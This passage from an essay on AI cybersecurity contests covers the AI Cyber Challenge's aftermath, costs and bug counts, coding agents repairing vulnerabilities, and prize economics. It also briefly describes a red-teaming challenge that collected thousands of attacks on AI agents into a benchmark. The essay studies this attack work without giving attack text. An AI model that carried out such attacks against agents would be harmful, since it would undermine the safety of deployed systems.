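Their remedy, OSS-CRS, is a free framework that handles the routine jobs and lets different teams' methods exchange results. They moved three of Team Atlanta's bug-finding systems into it in about eight person-days, leaving out some secondary components. They then tested eight open-source projects on a single computer, for up to 24 hours each and with a $50 limit on language-model spending per run. The tests found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. Maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed a fourth, and not yet replied about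 the other six.

With one run per project, the models would have cost at most $400, or $40 per bug. In the final, Team Atlanta spent about $555 per project on models alone. This shows that a small organisation could afford the cheaper version, but it doesn't prove that the cheaper version is as good, because the projects were different.

Eight days of work is very little after a two-year contest. An organiser could hold back a tenth of each prize until someone outside the team has installed the system on an ordinary computer and used it on a new project.

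By mid-2026, three teams had found many more flaws than all seven found during the contest. These are Woeste's figures:

| Team | Flaws found since the contest | Where | Already repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing Brain | 62 | 26 projects | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 projects | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | The Linux kernel and other software | Not given |

The total is 109 flaws, though two teams may have reported the same one. Fuzzing Brain came fourth in the final and 42-b3yond-6ug came sixth, so the ranking was a poor predictor of which systems would be useful later.

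These figures mostly show the teams using their own systems. It would be more impressive if maintainers ran the systems without help, but Woeste doesn't say how many do. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts both FuzzingBrain and OSS-CRS. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) announced OSS-CRS's move in April. According to Georgia Tech (2026), OSS-CRS gets mentoring, regular meetings and publicity as a "sandbox" project.

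Maintainers also need a reason to welcome the reports. Chin and colleagues report that the curl project closed its bug bounty after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Maintainers of FFmpeg, a video tool, complained that Google was sending them valid bug reports without fixes. OpenSSF and OSTIF plan to have people check findings before they reach maintainers. This should help, but those people will need to be paid for as long as the systems keep finding bugs.

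### Do stronger models make the systems obsolete?

For *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta gave the final's 63 flaws to general-purpose programming agents with default settings. The team tested ten combinations of agent software and language model, all available by February 2026. Each agent received an input that crashed the program and had up to three attempts to fix the flaw. The team then checked the repairs by hand.

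| | Correct repairs, out of 63 | Correct share of repairs that passed automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with a model from early 2025 | 33 | About 62% |
| Lowest result, early 2026 | About 36 | About 60% |
| Highest result, early 2026 | About 45 | About 80% |

The seven finalists' specialised systems had together repaired 43 flaws. Six months later, an agent that anyone could buy repaired about as many. The comparison favours the agent, because the finalists had to find the flaws themselves while dealing with dozens of projects at once. But it suggests that much of the repair software the teams wrote was useful only for a short time.

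Changing the model made more difference than changing the software around it. Each combination ran only once, so small gaps between them may be luck.

Xu and colleagues also found that a general agent did best. They gave 19 of the contest's Java flaws to Claude Code and to three kinds of specialised repair system they had rebuilt for the test. Claude Code repaired 16 and the best specialised system repaired 13, but Claude Code used far more tokens. The researchers accepted any repair that stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, so some of the 16 may be wrong.

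Specialised systems have also improved. *Prism* (2026) describes one that repaired 77 of 92 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, a rate at least 27 percentage points higher than that of any system it was compared with. *PatchIsland* reports 84 of 92 for a system that combines several agents. These scores aren't comparable with Team Atlanta's, because the set of flaws is larger and the checks may have differed.

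Security researcher Thomas Ptacek expects general models to outperform specialised approaches to finding software vulnerabilities. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, he says he had imagined AI agents using many specialised tools, including fuzzers and code indexers. Then Nicholas Carlini, another researcher, pointed a model at the publishing software Ghost without those tools and found a serious flaw that attackers could widely exploit. Ptacek connects this with Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. In a passage Willison (2026) quoted on 3 April, Ptacek predicted that within months, much important vulnerability research would consist of pointing an agent at some code and typing "find me zero days" (unreported flaws).

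Zhang and colleagues think models and conventional tools complement each other. Models still invent flaws and give different answers on different runs, so it helps to check their output with conventional tools. Better models should let teams build simpler systems.

Both views could be right about different parts of the job. A better model may be able to find flaws without a fuzzer to guide it, but a maintainer still needs proof that a flaw exists. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that about 30% of the flaws leading models flagged in Palo Alto Networks' products were false alarms, though the rate fell once the models had more information about the products. Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access, found one minor bug in curl and raised several false alarms. DARPA's final accepted a vulnerability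 only after an input had triggered it, a rule that would have filtered out many such false alarms.

Companies that sell security systems have an interest in this argument. One of them is AISLE, for which Fort wrote *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He reports that small, cheap models reproduced much of Mythos' analysis of its best-known discoveries, and concludes that the surrounding system matters more than the model. A critic in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* replies that the test gave the models hints. When the company Semgrep tried to recreate Mythos' conditions without hints, even other leading models couldn't identify the flaws. This is a serious objection to Fort's conclusion, because finding a flaw is much easier when you've been shown where to look.

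One technique from the contest also seems to help newer models. Team Atlanta had won with several independent methods, and in 2026 it asked an AI to choose the best of several agents' repairs. The chosen repairs were usually at least as good overall as the best single agent's, and three candidates were about as useful as ten. But choosing among candidates doesn't help if they are all wrong. Across all ten combinations, 145 repairs passed the automatic checks but were wrong, most often because they changed what the program did in normal use.

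### Reusing the tests

Test problems can outlast the systems built to solve them if researchers can get access to them. In its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, DARPA promised to release the final's challenges, data and telemetry in October 2025, once maintainers had heard about the real flaws. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues were still waiting for the official release of the competition data. Until that release, the people best placed to use the data were former participants, such as Xu and two of her colleagues, who had been on the Fuzzing Brain team.

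The delay did make it less likely that the models Team Atlanta tested in February had learnt the answers during training. The organiser could get most of this benefit and still help outsiders by releasing half the flaws immediately and the rest a year later.

The 2025 red-teaming challenge produced its main research tool, the ART benchmark, within months. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the organisers took up to five good attacks for each of the 44 behaviours on each of the 22 models. They collected 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840. A few researchers working alone would have struggled to cover almost every combination of behaviour and model.

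At least one AI company has used Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic published Claude Opus 4.5's score on it when releasing the model in November 2025. This is useful evidence of adoption, although Anthropic had sponsored the challenge that produced the benchmark. The published score doesn't show that the benchmark made the model more secure.

#### After the Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's 2016 contest is old enough to show what lasts a decade. Its programs ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest, so researchers couldn't use them on ordinary computers until Trail of Bits converted them. ForAllSecure turned its winning system, Mayhem, into a commercial product. Some participants also stayed in the field. Shellphish entered both contests, and Lacrosse's 2025 system used fuzzing methods that some team members had published in 2013 and 2016.

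In 2016, Mayhem and Shellphish's system both relied on fuzzing and on symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns in an equation and solves for values that reach a particular line. Fuzzing was still standard in 2025, but symbolic execution, which had looked like the most advanced technique in 2016, had become marginal. Only Team Atlanta used a form of it, and it contributed 1.7% of their system's results. The first contest may have helped to train people for the second, but DARPA waited seven years to start another one.

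### Evidence from older prizes

Economic historians can follow prizes for much longer. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) studied the Royal Agricultural Society of England's competitions for farm machinery between 1839 and 1939. Organisers often offer prizes in fields that are already popular, which makes the prizes look more effective than they are. But for part of the period the society rotated its prize categories on a fixed schedule, so popularity couldn't explain the results. The prizes attracted many more entries and seem to have improved the quality of patents in the same fields, and medals had more effect than money.

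In *Prizes, Publicity and Patents* (2013), Moser and Nicholas studied the Great Exhibition of 1851, where judges gave awards to inventions that already existed. Afterwards, American patenting rose by 40% in the technologies that won, compared with technologies that were exhibited but didn't win. The result held when the researchers allowed for earlier trends, which makes it less likely that the judges had just picked technologies where patenting was about to rise anyway.

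These studies are better evidence of cause and effect than anything available for the AI Cyber Challenge. But they mostly count patents, and many farm machines stay useful for decades, whereas a program built around a 2025 language model may not stay useful for a year. The studies support the general claim that prizes can increase innovation, but a funder can learn little from them about how much to expect from a particular AI contest.

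### Engineering or understanding?

A critic could say that contests reward engineering and publicity more than understanding. The AI Cyber Challenge gives this complaint some support, because its ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. A team that spent six months finding out why its method worked would have gained nothing unless the method improved.

The publicity may still be worthwhile if Moser and Nicholas are right that it helped to encourage later inventions. The AI Cyber Challenge also eventually added to researchers' understanding. Zhang and colleagues' study was a runner-up for the distinguished paper award at USENIX Security 2026, a leading conference, and one of 36 papers recognised from 3,028 submissions, according to Georgia Tech. But ARPA-H and Team Atlanta had to fund that study separately. An organiser that wants explanations as well as systems should set aside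 money for that research before the contest begins.

ARIA has funded tools and fundamental research alongside its Arena. It argues in its thesis that tools are unlikely to be secure unless people attack them in live conditions, but that "empirical iteration without theory is guesswork". It gives the example of Claude Shannon. Engineers were already sending digital messages before him, but his theory, which defined information mathematically, helped them design much better systems. ARIA hopes for similar foundations for AI security, including proofs of what an attacker can and can't do.

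The thesis also covers what happens after a tool wins. ARIA plans to send engineers to help other organisations install the tools, and to introduce promising teams to investors and customers. It wants all three tracks to continue with industry support after its own funding ends. This is a better plan for adoption than only publishing the code, but ARIA hasn't yet had to carry it out.

Paying for theory and a contest in the same programme doesn't guarantee that either will help the other. A proof may take three years, while the Arena's teams need something that works this quarter. Theorists may also study simplified agents that no team would enter in the contest.

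ARIA could connect the tracks by using some Arena sessions as experiments. One of ARIA's research questions is whether agents should talk to each other freely or only in a restricted language. Theorists could predict which kinds of attack a restricted language would stop. ARIA could then run the same agents against the same red teams under both rules, and pay the teams for taking part, whichever rule proved safer.
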